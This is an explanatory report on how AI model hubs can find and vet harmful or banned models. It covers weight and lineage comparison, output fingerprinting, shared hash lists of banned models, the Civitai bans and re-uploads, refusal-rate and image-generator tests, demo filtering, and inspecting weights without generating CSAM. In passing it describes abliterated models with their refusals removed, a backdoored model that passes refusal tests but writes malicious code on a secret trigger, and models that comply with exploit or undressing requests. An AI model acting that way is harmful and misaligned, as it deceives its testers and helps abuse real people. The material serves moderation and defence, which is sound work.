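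The tool also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, the short lists of numbers that scale and shift each layer's signals, and a mathematical summary of each table's structure. It combines the four similarity scores, s₁ to s₄, into a probability that the models are related:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + a₄s₄)).

Bin Adil and Aamir set the constants c and a₁ to a₄ using artificial pairs of models whose relationship they knew. The tool reports a match if p is at least 0.90 and an inconclusive result if p is at least 0.50 but below 0.90.

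They tested it on 13 published models whose parents were well documented, and it identified the right parent every time. Among 107 pairs of unrelated models, the highest probability was 0.66, so there were no false alarms. But with only 107 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, a hub that compared 4,000 new models a day with a single banned model would get over 100 false alarms daily.

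Weight comparison works on many compressed copies. A version of the language model Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. At that level of compression, the comparison can identify the parent model but can't always distinguish a compressed copy from a light fine-tune.

The tool found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, and it can't read PyTorch's pickle files. It also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because the new model has none of the old one's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool would work against someone determined to disguise a model's origin.

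The computing and storage needed are manageable. At two minutes per model, six machines could keep up with 4,000 uploads a day, and 100 machines could go through 3 million existing models in about six weeks. Each model's stored sample takes only about 1.5 MB, so the hub can compare it with newly banned models without reading the original file again.

### Siblings, merges and adapters

Most models that a hub bans are derivatives, which makes their copies harder to identify. Two fine-tunes of the same base model can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more even if they were made independently. A hub that looked for matches with a banned fine-tune would therefore flag many legitimate models from the same base.

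To avoid this, the hub can subtract the base model's weights and compare only the changes. Separate training runs usually produce very different changes. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same idea to work out which models went into a merge. If b is the base model's sample, x₁ and x₂ are samples from two suspected ingredients and y is a sample from the merged model, the tool finds the proportions β₁ and β₂ that come closest to satisfying

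y − b = β₁(x₁ − b) + β₂(x₂ − b).

One model's maker had published the proportions of its three source models as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous because it couldn't rule out an ordinary fine-tune with enough confidence. The method also needs a list of possible source models, so a hub could use it to look for banned models it has on record but not for unknown ones.

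LoRA adapters, which make up most of the tailored image generators, contain only the changes to a base model's weights, so there is no need to subtract the base. An adapter stores two small tables, A and B, and changes the base model's weights by their product, BA, multiplied by a constant. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, calculated the cosine between these products for 168 adapters trained for image recognition. The average was 0.42 for adapters they trained separately on the same base for the same task, 0.014 for different tasks on the same base, and almost zero for different bases.

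They also looked for particular adapters inside compressed merges of two, four or seven adapters. They could perfectly distinguish merges that contained the adapter from merges that left it out. Telling merges apart was much harder when they replaced the adapter with another they had trained separately for the same base model and task. In that case, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, they detected only 52% of the merges that contained the original.

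That would be a serious weakness in a dispute over who copied whom. It may matter less to a hub looking for copies of a banned deepfake adapter, because a separately trained adapter of the same woman would probably break the same rule. But Kawamoto and colleagues tested image classifiers, and the results could differ for adapters that generate faces.

### Working out which model came first

Similarity between two models doesn't show which one was made from the other. A hub needs to know this because if somebody made a harmful model from a harmless one, the harmless one should stay up.

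Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, infer the direction from the proportion of extreme values among the weights. They measure this with kurtosis, which for weights w with mean μ is

average of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ (average of (w − μ)²)².

One study found that kurtosis usually falls during fine-tuning, so the model with the higher value is probably the parent. Its method measures the distance between each pair of models, then chooses the family tree with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

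The method identified 83% of the links correctly in a collection of 105 models that mixed full fine-tuning with adapters. Accuracy was higher when all the models were trained the same way, at 94% for full fine-tuning and 96–100% for adapters. On five real versions of Stable Diffusion, the method made one mistake, treating one version as a child of its sibling. Someone must also specify whether each model received general training or specialised fine-tuning, because general training raises kurtosis.

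Checking every pair among 3 million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. A hub looking only for descendants of banned models would need far fewer. Researchers are still looking for better signals. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), for example, uses the mathematical structure of the weight tables to distinguish close relatives from distant ones.

### Comparing outputs

A hub has the weights of the models it hosts, so it will usually compare those. But a Space may pass requests to a model on another company's computers, and some commercial services sell access to tailored models without revealing the files. In these cases an investigator can compare only the models' outputs.

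*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests text models by sending the same random prompts to the known model and the suspected derivative. The prompts exclude any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". If the first token (a word or part of a word) of the two models' answers matches on m of T prompts, their similarity is μ = m ÷ T.

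This number means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are not its parent. For each control, with similarity μᵢ, a z-test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. The usual formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2q(1 − q) ÷ T),

where q is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose the suspect agrees with a banned model on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 30%. Then q is 0.35 and z is about 4.7, which would happen by chance about once in 700,000 tests. If the figures were 33% and 30%, z would be only 1.4, which is too weak to count.

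The suspected parent has to beat every control. Testing against many controls makes a chance result more likely, so the method uses a stricter threshold. With ten controls, the strongest result must have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on.

With 3,000 prompts, the method had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% on two collections with a total of 483 derived models. More prompts increased recall but reduced precision, because the test also detected similarities between models that had similar training data but were not derived from each other. Choosing the prompts carefully reduced the number needed to about 500.

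The choice of controls matters greatly. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which had more specialised models. A hub looking for descendants of a banned fine-tune should also include the original base model as a control. Otherwise the test could wrongly flag other fine-tunes of the same base as descendants of the banned model.

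*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses specially designed prompts and reports almost no false positives across about 700 suspect models, but designing hundreds of prompts takes a lot of computing. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible relatives that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) builds family trees from the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. This works because a child model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples.

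In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) test image generators by producing 1,000 images from a single prompt. They estimate how many independent ways the images vary and compare the result with images from the base model. The test correctly identified every unmodified base model and detected most of the adapters, but it classified one trained on pictures of food as the unmodified base. A separate test of whether a model belonged to the same family wrongly excluded an adapter trained on satellite images. The method can often show that a service has altered a standard model, but not which adapter it is using.

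### What a shared parent proves

Harmful and harmless derivatives can have the same parent, so a hub that removed every model derived from Illustrious would also remove models for making ordinary drawings.

Even if a model descends from a banned one, it may not be harmful. Someone might retrain an abliterated model to refuse harmful requests again, and a merge might contain so little of a banned model that none of the harmful behaviour remains.

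Lineage is more useful for deciding what to examine. If a hub confirms that one model produces sexual images of children, it has good reason to check that model's descendants before checking uploads at random. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that when researchers discover a flaw in a base model, an organisation could similarly use lineage to find which of its other models might share it.

### What a signature proves

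A publisher can sign a model to make its origin easier to verify. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the files and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files have not changed since the holder of the secret key signed them.

Signing protects users from impostors. If a well-known laboratory signs its models, somebody who uploads a malicious copy under a similar name can't produce the laboratory's signature. But a signature doesn't show that a model is safe. The maker of a password stealer or a deepfake adapter can sign it just as easily, and can usually create a new key after a hub bans the old one.

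Signing also reveals little about which model another was derived from. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. The new uploader can sign the derivative and name a parent model, but the signature only proves who made that claim.

### The Civitai bans and re-uploads

Civitai's policy changes in 2025 tested what happens to models after a hub bans them. On 23 April the site tightened its rules under pressure from the companies that handle card payments. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, stopped people from earning money from content featuring real people, and made that content harder to find.

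A month later, Civitai banned such content completely, saying in its 22 May announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), that it was removing every model and image of a real person, however innocent. It described this as a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another hub, TensorArt, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

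Civitai gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Some users had already begun organising an archive, and they copied models to Hugging Face in bulk. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the names and hashes of the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000. 404 Media checked these records against the archivists' index and traced more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. They had generic names there, so a search for the person depicted would not have found them.

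These 5,000 were only about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, so the ban may have made many of the others harder to get. But 404 Media could trace only the copies the archivists had indexed, and volunteers were still adding more.

Wang and colleagues later examined an outside archive that lists models from many hubs. By the end of May 2026 it had 8,318 tailored models. Civitai had removed 997 of them (12%), but all 997 were still publicly accessible through the archive.

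The archive accounted for 62% of the tailored models added across the eight hubs in April 2025, mostly because of the large batch that appeared the day after Civitai's first policy change. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but the timing doesn't prove that developers moved. Every tailored model on the archive was a copy from another hub, so the archive's operators may have imported the batch without the original developers' involvement.

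The archive relies on Hugging Face to store many of its files. For 2,099 of the tailored models, it linked to 3,820 different files on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded across 942 repositories. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files. Not everything in these repositories breaks Hugging Face's rules, but a small team could review the 424 accounts by hand.

Some hubs routinely copy models from each other. Across the eight hubs, 9,760 tailored models (41%) had labels showing that the hub had copied them from elsewhere. On SeaArt, 749 of the 806 tailored models came from Civitai.

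### Sharing a list of banned models

Wang and colleagues propose that hubs notify each other when they remove a model and share its hash. Other hubs could then block exact copies before anyone downloaded them. Organisations that fight child abuse already share hashes of illegal images, and doing the same for models would take few resources.

The 5,000 Civitai re-uploads that 404 Media found matched hashes that Civitai already had, so Hugging Face could have recognised them at upload if Civitai had shared a list of those hashes and Hugging Face had agreed to use it. Blocking the uploads would also have left the outside archive's links with no files behind them, even if its operators had refused to cooperate.

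The list would not catch compressed, merged or retrained versions. Hubs could also share samples of the weights, but people would need to review the matches because comparing weights can give wrong results.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Civitai's ban covered every real person, and the re-uploaded models included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might use for satire. Hugging Face doesn't forbid all likenesses. If it automatically removed everything Civitai had removed, Civitai's payment companies would in effect be setting Hugging Face's rules.

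Each entry should therefore give the reason for the removal, so that other hubs can apply their own policies. Hubs could begin with models made to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, since hubs agree most on prohibiting these. They could add more categories later, but starting with everything any hub prohibits would cause constant disputes.

Mistakes in the list would also spread to every hub that used it. If 1% of 10,000 entries were wrong and eight hubs automatically blocked every match, all eight could block 100 legitimate models, whose makers might have to appeal to each hub separately. If a hub added the results of Wang and colleagues' classifier to the list without human review, about 12% of those entries would be wrong.

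A wrong entry in the shared hash list could affect many uploads. For example, a repository with a harmful adapter may also contain an unaltered copy of a popular base model. If a moderator bans the repository and adds the hash of every file in it to the list, other hubs would block the base model wherever it appeared. To prevent this, moderators should list only files they have confirmed as harmful, and check that none of the hashes belongs to a widely used model.

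For most categories, hubs should hold a matching upload for review rather than delete it. When one hub corrects an entry, the others should receive the correction automatically and restore what they blocked. The hubs would also have to keep the list private, since people looking for banned models could use the hashes to find surviving copies.

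## Testing what a model does

Comparing files can reveal that a model is related to a banned one, but it can't identify a harmful model that nobody has examined before. If that model's page is also blank, the most direct way to find out what it does is to run it. In a behavioural test, a person or program gives a model chosen inputs and judges the outputs.

### Setting up a test

Suppose a hub suspects that an adapter with no description makes sexual images of a real woman. To check, a tester has to load it with the right base model, because it won't work properly with the wrong one. If the uploader didn't name the base, the tester can use the sizes of the adapter's tables to narrow it down to a family of models, but may have to try several members of that family. Full models don't need a separate base, but they were only 37% of the tailored image generators that Wang and colleagues found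 on Hugging Face, and an even smaller share on the other hubs.

The tester also needs the trigger. Most uploaders disclose at least one, but 71% of the models with disclosed triggers have several, and one has 499. If the model's page doesn't list a trigger, the file name or the notes that the training software left in the file's header may contain clues. With the wrong trigger, a harmful adapter can behave much like its base model, so a clean result is weak evidence that the adapter is harmless.

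The prompts should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Many image generators will produce a nude on request, but an adapter that produces one when the prompt is "a woman reading in a library" was probably trained mostly on nudes. Image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The tester should make several pictures per prompt and record the seed, the number that determines the noise, so that someone else can repeat the test.

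Loading a model may run malicious code, so a hub should test it on an isolated computer with no internet connection and no stored passwords. Some tests are also illegal. Generating an image of child sexual abuse can be a crime even if the purpose is moderation, so a hub needs a way to check models suspected of producing such images without generating any. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) addresses this problem.

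Next, a person or another AI model scores the outputs. The scoring criteria should match the hub's rule. If the rule forbids sexual images of real people, the scorer has to judge both whether the picture is sexual and whether it shows a real person. A general harmfulness rating covers only part of that.

The tester then gives the base model the same prompts with the same seeds. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the scores of the suspected model on n prompts, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of the base model, the average difference is

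D = ((t₁ − b₁) + (t₂ − b₂) + … + (tₙ − bₙ)) ÷ n.

For example, if an adapter scores 4, 5, 3 and 4 on four prompts and its base model scores 3, 3, 3 and 4, D is 0.75. Without the comparison, the hub might blame the adapter for something its base model already did.

The hub needs a threshold score above which it sends a model to a reviewer. It can set one by running the test on models that people have already judged. Raising the threshold gives reviewers fewer harmless models to check but misses more harmful ones.

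### The test of 170 tailored image generators

Wang and colleagues compared 170 tailored models with 18 base models to check whether the tailored ones could produce what was advertised. They chose 11 tailored models from each of their 17 kinds of harmful service, except for two kinds that had fewer than 11.

They took two prompts for each kind of service from a public collection of harmful prompts, 34 in all. They tried the tailored models with and without the developers' triggers, which they put at the start of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that can read images, then scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, how good it looked and how harmful it was:

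| Models and prompts | Trigger | Match to prompt | Quality | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, all prompts | no | 2.82 | 3.73 | 3.07 |
| Tailored models, all prompts | no | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.12 |
| Tailored models, all prompts | yes | 2.66 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Tailored models, own speciality | no | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Tailored models, own speciality | yes | 3.01 | 4.04 | 3.49 |

The tailored models were hardly more harmful than the base models across all 34 prompts (a difference of 0.05), but the difference was 0.35 on prompts for their own speciality and 0.42 with triggers. A hub that tested every upload with the same general prompts would therefore miss most of the effect. The hub needs some idea of what a model is for before it can choose prompts that reveal the harm.

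Even the larger differences may be partly due to the prompts. The base models' 3.07 appears to be an average over all 34 prompts, whereas the 3.42 covers only the prompts that matched each tailored model's speciality. If sexual prompts tend to produce higher scores from any model, and more of the matching prompts were sexual, the gap would look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by sampling nearly every kind of service equally, but 62% of the models in their full collection offered more than one kind. Testing each base model on exactly the same prompts as its derivative would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

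However, the averages may hide larger gaps for particular services, because they combine pornography with subjects as different as spam and medical misinformation. The models also followed the prompts only moderately well, so some pictures may have scored low for harmfulness because the model failed to draw what the prompt described.

The test served its original purpose of showing that tailored models can produce harmful pictures, but it would be much less useful for telling them apart from general models. Wang and colleagues give only the average scores, 3.07 and 3.42, so the spread of individual models' scores has to be assumed. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, a threshold halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the tailored models and 40% of the general ones. If 1% of uploads were tailored for harm, only about 1.5% of the flags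 would be correct. Halving the standard deviation to 0.35 would raise that to only 2.2%.

The small gap makes sense because a capable general model can already draw many of the things that a tailored model specialises in. The tailored model's maker has often added a particular person, character or pose, which a harmfulness score may not reflect. For example, a picture of an invented woman could get the same score as a picture of somebody's former girlfriend.

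A more specific test would work better for likeness adapters. A base model usually draws a different face for each seed if the prompt just asks for "a woman". If an adapter draws the same face every time, its maker probably trained it on one person or fictional character. Face-comparison software can check for this automatically, and the prompts can be harmless, so nobody has to produce a sexual image. The test wouldn't show who the woman is or whether she consented, and the hub may learn this only if she reports the adapter.

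### Refusal rates

A common behavioural test for language models is to send a model a list of harmful requests and measure the fraction it refuses, called its refusal rate.

Deciding what counts as a refusal can be hard. A simple program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miscount an answer that begins with a warning and then gives full instructions. It will also count an answer as compliance if the model agrees to help but writes something useless. A second language model can judge the whole answer, though people should check a sample of its decisions.

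The developer of one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, Stokel-Walker reports. That figure is hard to interpret without the list of requests. If the list had 200 requests, 7.5% would be 15 refusals, and the rate on similar requests could by chance be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. To measure the effect of the editing, someone would also have to run the original GLM-5.3 on the same list, because a drop from 90% would mean the editing removed nearly all the model's refusals, while a drop from 10% would mean it changed very little.

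A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model can do what it's asked to do. A very small abliterated model might have a refusal rate of zero but answer every request for ransomware with code that doesn't run.

Anthropic's September tests of GLM-5.3, which Stokel-Walker summarises, measured the model's ability and its refusals separately. The model had a 12% success rate with browser exploits, and it complied fully after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. The two results together are more worrying than either alone.

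An attacker with a 12% success rate can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of producing at least one working exploit (1 − 0.88¹⁰). In practice, some vulnerabilities are harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one might help less. A tester who tried only once would have an 88% chance of seeing a failure and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

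Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks takes a lot of work because someone has to set up vulnerable software and check whether the attack works, while a refusal test needs only a few hundred short answers. A hub could therefore test a base model's ability once and run only the refusal test on its derivatives, since removing a model's refusals usually leaves most of its other abilities intact. This shortcut would fail for a derivative that someone had also trained to be better at cyberattacks.

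None of these results shows what a model is for. A language model that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant refuses very little because it continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, even if the new training examples are harmless. Some people remove refusals on purpose because the original model declines legitimate requests, such as a network defender's questions about malware.

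A hub can test whether the original model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a stuck computer program. If it refused many of them, the uploader had a plausible innocent reason for editing it. But the editing tends to remove justified and unjustified refusals together, so the test can't show which ones the uploader wanted to remove. The hub then has to rely on its rules to decide whether to allow the edited model.

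A high refusal rate can also be misleading. A model with a backdoor may refuse every harmful request in the test and still produce malicious code when a prompt contains its secret trigger. Adding ordinary prompts would hardly improve the test unless one happened to contain the trigger.

### The cost of testing every model

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026. Suppose that testing one takes ten minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and that renting a GPU costs $2 an hour. Testing all of them would take

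2,900,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 483,000 GPU-hours,

at a cost of about $967,000. With 1,000 GPUs, the work would take 20 days. Keeping up with 4,000 new models a day would then require about 28 GPUs running constantly, which would cost roughly $490,000 a year.

The ten minutes and the $2 are assumptions, and the total changes in proportion to both. Testing a small text classifier might take seconds. Testing an image generator could take much longer than ten minutes if it requires 50 pictures with the trigger, 50 without and another 100 from the base model. The hub can save some of this time by reusing the base model's results for all of that model's adapters, as long as it uses the same prompts and seeds.

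Testing very large models could cost more than testing all the rest. A language model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per weight. Many data-centre GPUs have around 80 GB of memory, so at least 25 would be needed just to hold the weights. If 1% of the models on the site each needed 32 GPUs for an hour, those 29,000 models would add almost $1.9 million.

Many uploads won't load. Some lack a configuration file, need an old version of a program or are adapters for an unnamed base model. A person can often work out what is missing, but if one model in ten needed ten minutes of a person's time, the total would be about 48,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. The hub could skip these models, but then uploaders who gave no instructions would get less scrutiny than those who explained how to run their models.

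The calculation also treats each repository as one unchanging model. But uploaders replace files, and Protect AI's scan of Hugging Face covered about three versions per repository. Testing three versions of each would roughly triple the cost. Some repositories also contain more than 100 separate model files, each of which would need its own test.

Reviewing the results could be the largest job. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of 2.9 million models, people would have to check 145,000 false alarms. Each test covers only the harms that somebody has written prompts for, so a hub that added tests for malware, deepfakes and hate speech would pay for each one.

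A company the size of Hugging Face can afford about $1 million, so cost alone is not a good reason to avoid behavioural testing. But that amount would pay for only a single, shallow check of the models that are easy to run. For image generators, the testing would also be poor at distinguishing models made for abuse from those that could merely be used for it.

### Demos on Hugging Face

A hub can't see what people do with a model after they download it. People who use a Space, however, send their prompts and pictures through Hugging Face's website, often to a model running on the company's computers. Hugging Face could therefore check how people use a Space as well as what its model can do.

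In their AI Forensics report, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the safeguards on these demos, what the models behind them could do and the requests people made.

To check for safeguards, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 per category. They had GLM-5.2, another open language model, read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video and look for any moderation of inputs or outputs. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. According to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 had any moderation.

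Those few mostly used a safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion. The checker examines each picture the Space generates before the user sees it. If it finds the picture sexually explicit, the Space displays an error message instead. The developers of the other Spaces could have added the same kind of check.

Reading the code has some limits. GLM-5.2 may have misunderstood some programs, and Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that misclassification is possible. The review also covered only safeguards that a developer had written into the Space. It would have missed any blocking by another company's service that the Space sent requests to, and any training that led a model to avoid nudity.

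The researchers directly tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and seven of them undressed a computer-generated person. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but they were the ones visitors were most likely to see first. The researchers used only one wording and didn't try to get around any safeguards, so a different request might have worked on the two models that didn't comply. The test shows that the other seven could undress someone in an image, but it doesn't show that their developers intended this. Most of the seven were advertised as general image editors, according to WIRED.

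Bouchaud and Semenzin's own Spaces, which never produced a picture, received 1,081 requests in 33 languages. About 790 (73%) were sexual, and about 655 of those were attempts to sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, who was a woman in 95% of cases.

About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. A follow-up note puts such requests at up to 4.5% of all requests, slightly below the 4.9% these figures imply. Either way, the Spaces received several of them a day without advertising anything sexual.

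Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't presented their Spaces as adult tools. That is reasonable for Spaces that advertise adult content, but ordinary image editors might receive a smaller share of sexual requests. Someone who wants to remove a background has many working tools available, while someone whose request ChatGPT has refused may try one unfamiliar Space after another. These Spaces also never worked, so some users probably reworded their requests and tried again, and each new wording would count as a distinct submission.

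The researchers also can't tell how many people were involved. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so the 1,081 submissions could have come from 1,000 people or from 100. They don't know how many of the pictures showed real people either. These gaps are good reasons not to apply the percentages to all of Hugging Face, but they don't change the main finding that people regularly try to use ordinary-looking demos for sexual abuse.

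### Can Hugging Face filter its demos?

According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which cites WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted but considered platform-wide filtering technically impossible. If 97% of the audited Spaces had no moderation, few of their developers had adopted such safeguards.

Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that the company "can easily filter what is coming in and coming out of a system". He said that the platform had no safeguards and that most developers chose not to add their own.

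When people use a model they have downloaded, Hugging Face never receives the prompts or the pictures, so it can't filter them. It could ask developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, but other people can remove that training.

Spaces are more complicated because each one is a separate program that its developer can write in almost any way. One takes a photograph and a sentence, another takes a voice recording, and a third might take a spreadsheet. No single filter could process everything that passes through more than a million Spaces, so filtering the whole platform with one filter may well be impossible.

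A filter can still be useful without covering every Space. In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) reported that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces (about 46) used Gradio, a framework that gives other programs a standard way to send requests and receive results. Hugging Face owns Gradio, so it could offer developers a built-in safety check and turn it on by default for image editing.

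Bouchaud and Faddoul used Gradio's standard connection to build an automatic test. Their program asks a Space to undress the person in a picture, then checks the result for nudity and compares the face with the original. The face comparison is needed because a nude picture with a different face isn't an intimate image of the person in the photograph. Software for both checks is freely available. They ran the program on Hugging Face and found several Spaces that could undress people.

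They don't claim the test is foolproof. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a nudity detector will miss pictures that sexualise a clothed person, which some users of the experimental Spaces had requested. The test also doesn't cover tools that produce a celebrity's face without an uploaded picture, though a hub could add software that recognises celebrities.

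Testing a Space before or after publication doesn't filter what its users do, so this work only partly answers Hugging Face's objection, though it does make the objection less important. If a Space failed the test, Hugging Face could take it offline until its developer added an output check. People who restore old photographs could then go back to using it. Testing 500 Spaces would cost about $170, assuming as before that each test takes ten minutes at $2 an hour.

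Filtering individual requests could also be much more precise than testing uploads, because abuse was so common among requests to the experimental Spaces. If a filter caught 90% of the 655 requests to sexualise someone and wrongly blocked 5% of the other 426, it would correctly block about 590 requests and wrongly block 21, for a precision of about 97%. Precision would be lower on a Space that attracted fewer abusive requests, but the filter would still check actual requests instead of predicting what a model's users might do.

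The main objection to such a filter is privacy. People use Spaces for personal letters, medical images and family photographs, and some would not want everything they submit checked. The hub could limit the intrusion by checking only what people submit to image and video tools and deleting each picture immediately afterward. It would also have to accept some unfair refusals, because the software can't determine whether a woman is editing a picture of herself.

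In the Joint Economic Committee's letter, Senator Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, what specific technical limits had stopped it. She also asked how the company reviewed image-editing Spaces before they became public, whether it used any automatic filters, and how it divided responsibility for preventing misuse among itself, the Space's operator and the model's developer. Answers would show whether the company had tested a filter on its most popular image editors or had only ruled out a site-wide filter.

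Neither Hugging Face nor the committee appears to have published a reply. WIRED reported that some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after it contacted the company, but it could not confirm that its enquiry was the reason. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced a general filter for Spaces since then.

A filter would most affect people who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves, and Spaces make abuse easiest for those same people. The filter would not stop someone who can download the model and run it at home.

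## Examining weights without producing output

Testers can't always vet a suspect model by running it. Doing so may be a crime if the model makes CSAM, and it won't expose a backdoor unless the tester knows the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years.

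A hub can instead look for evidence inside the model, either by analysing its weights or by running it, recording its internal signals and stopping before it produces a picture.

### What testers may lawfully do

American law has no exemption for testing whether an AI system can produce CSAM, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a failed attempt to generate such material is unlawful, whatever the tester's intention. The same problem affects attempts to make a model reproduce its training images. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that current methods rely on prompting for the illegal material.

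The law is uncertain in some cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. A district court has since suggested that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, but not its production, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Neither ruling helps testers much, because they can't know in advance what a model will generate.

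Britain is setting up a scheme for authorised testing. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations that give approved testers a defence when they investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or test whether a general-purpose tool can create it. The defence can cover making indecent images of children, possessing a model built to produce them, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees.

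The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes CSAM, as possible testers. It is unclear whether a model hub would qualify. The power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence was not yet operational. A hub that ran such a test now would have no authorisation.

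Testing a model of a particular adult raises a similar problem. If a woman reports an adapter that makes nude pictures of her, a reviewer who checks her claim by generating one creates another intimate image of her.

### The Bristol framework

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, published by University of Bristol researchers in February 2026, proposes a way to audit image generators without making pictures. It also allows for uploaders who disguise the prompts that produce illegal images. The framework combines four methods, each of which uses a different kind of evidence:

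- Embedding analysis looks at embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words and images. If an adapter gives a harmless-looking word nearly the same numbers as a forbidden subject, the word may be a disguised trigger.
- Trajectory classification uses the steps by which an image generator turns random noise into a picture. A classifier measures the path through these steps and judges where it is heading, without the finished picture.
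- Parameter inspection measures the weights themselves, such as how large the changes from the base model are and which way they point.
- Neural network encoding uses a second network to condense a model's weights into a short code, which a classifier can compare with the codes of other models.

Using several methods can help because one may detect a disguise that defeats another. But the researchers left controlled experiments to future work, so the framework is a plan with no measured detection rate. Other groups have since tested methods much like two of its parts.

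### Reading what an adapter learned

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an adapter's subject from its weights alone, a form of parameter inspection. They did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and describe it in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*.

Let ΔW be the changes that an adapter makes to one layer's weights. If x is the signal entering the layer, the adapter adds ΔWx to the signal coming out. In the simplest case,

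ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w.

Here a is the cue that activates the adapter, aᵀx measures how strongly the cue is present in the signal x, w is the direction in which the adapter pushes the output, and γ scales the push. Whatever the adapter adds is therefore a multiple of w. Suppose a is (1, 0), w is (3, 4) and γ is 1. The adapter adds (6, 8) for a signal of (2, 5), which contains the cue at strength 2, and nothing for a signal of (0, 5), which doesn't contain the cue.

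Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds this direction from ΔW. Scaled to a length of 1, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which Africa and colleagues call u₁. Making the adapter stronger doesn't change u₁. Choosing a different trigger word should mainly change a, because the adapter still has to push the picture towards the same subject. Real adapters push in several directions, and u₁ is the strongest.

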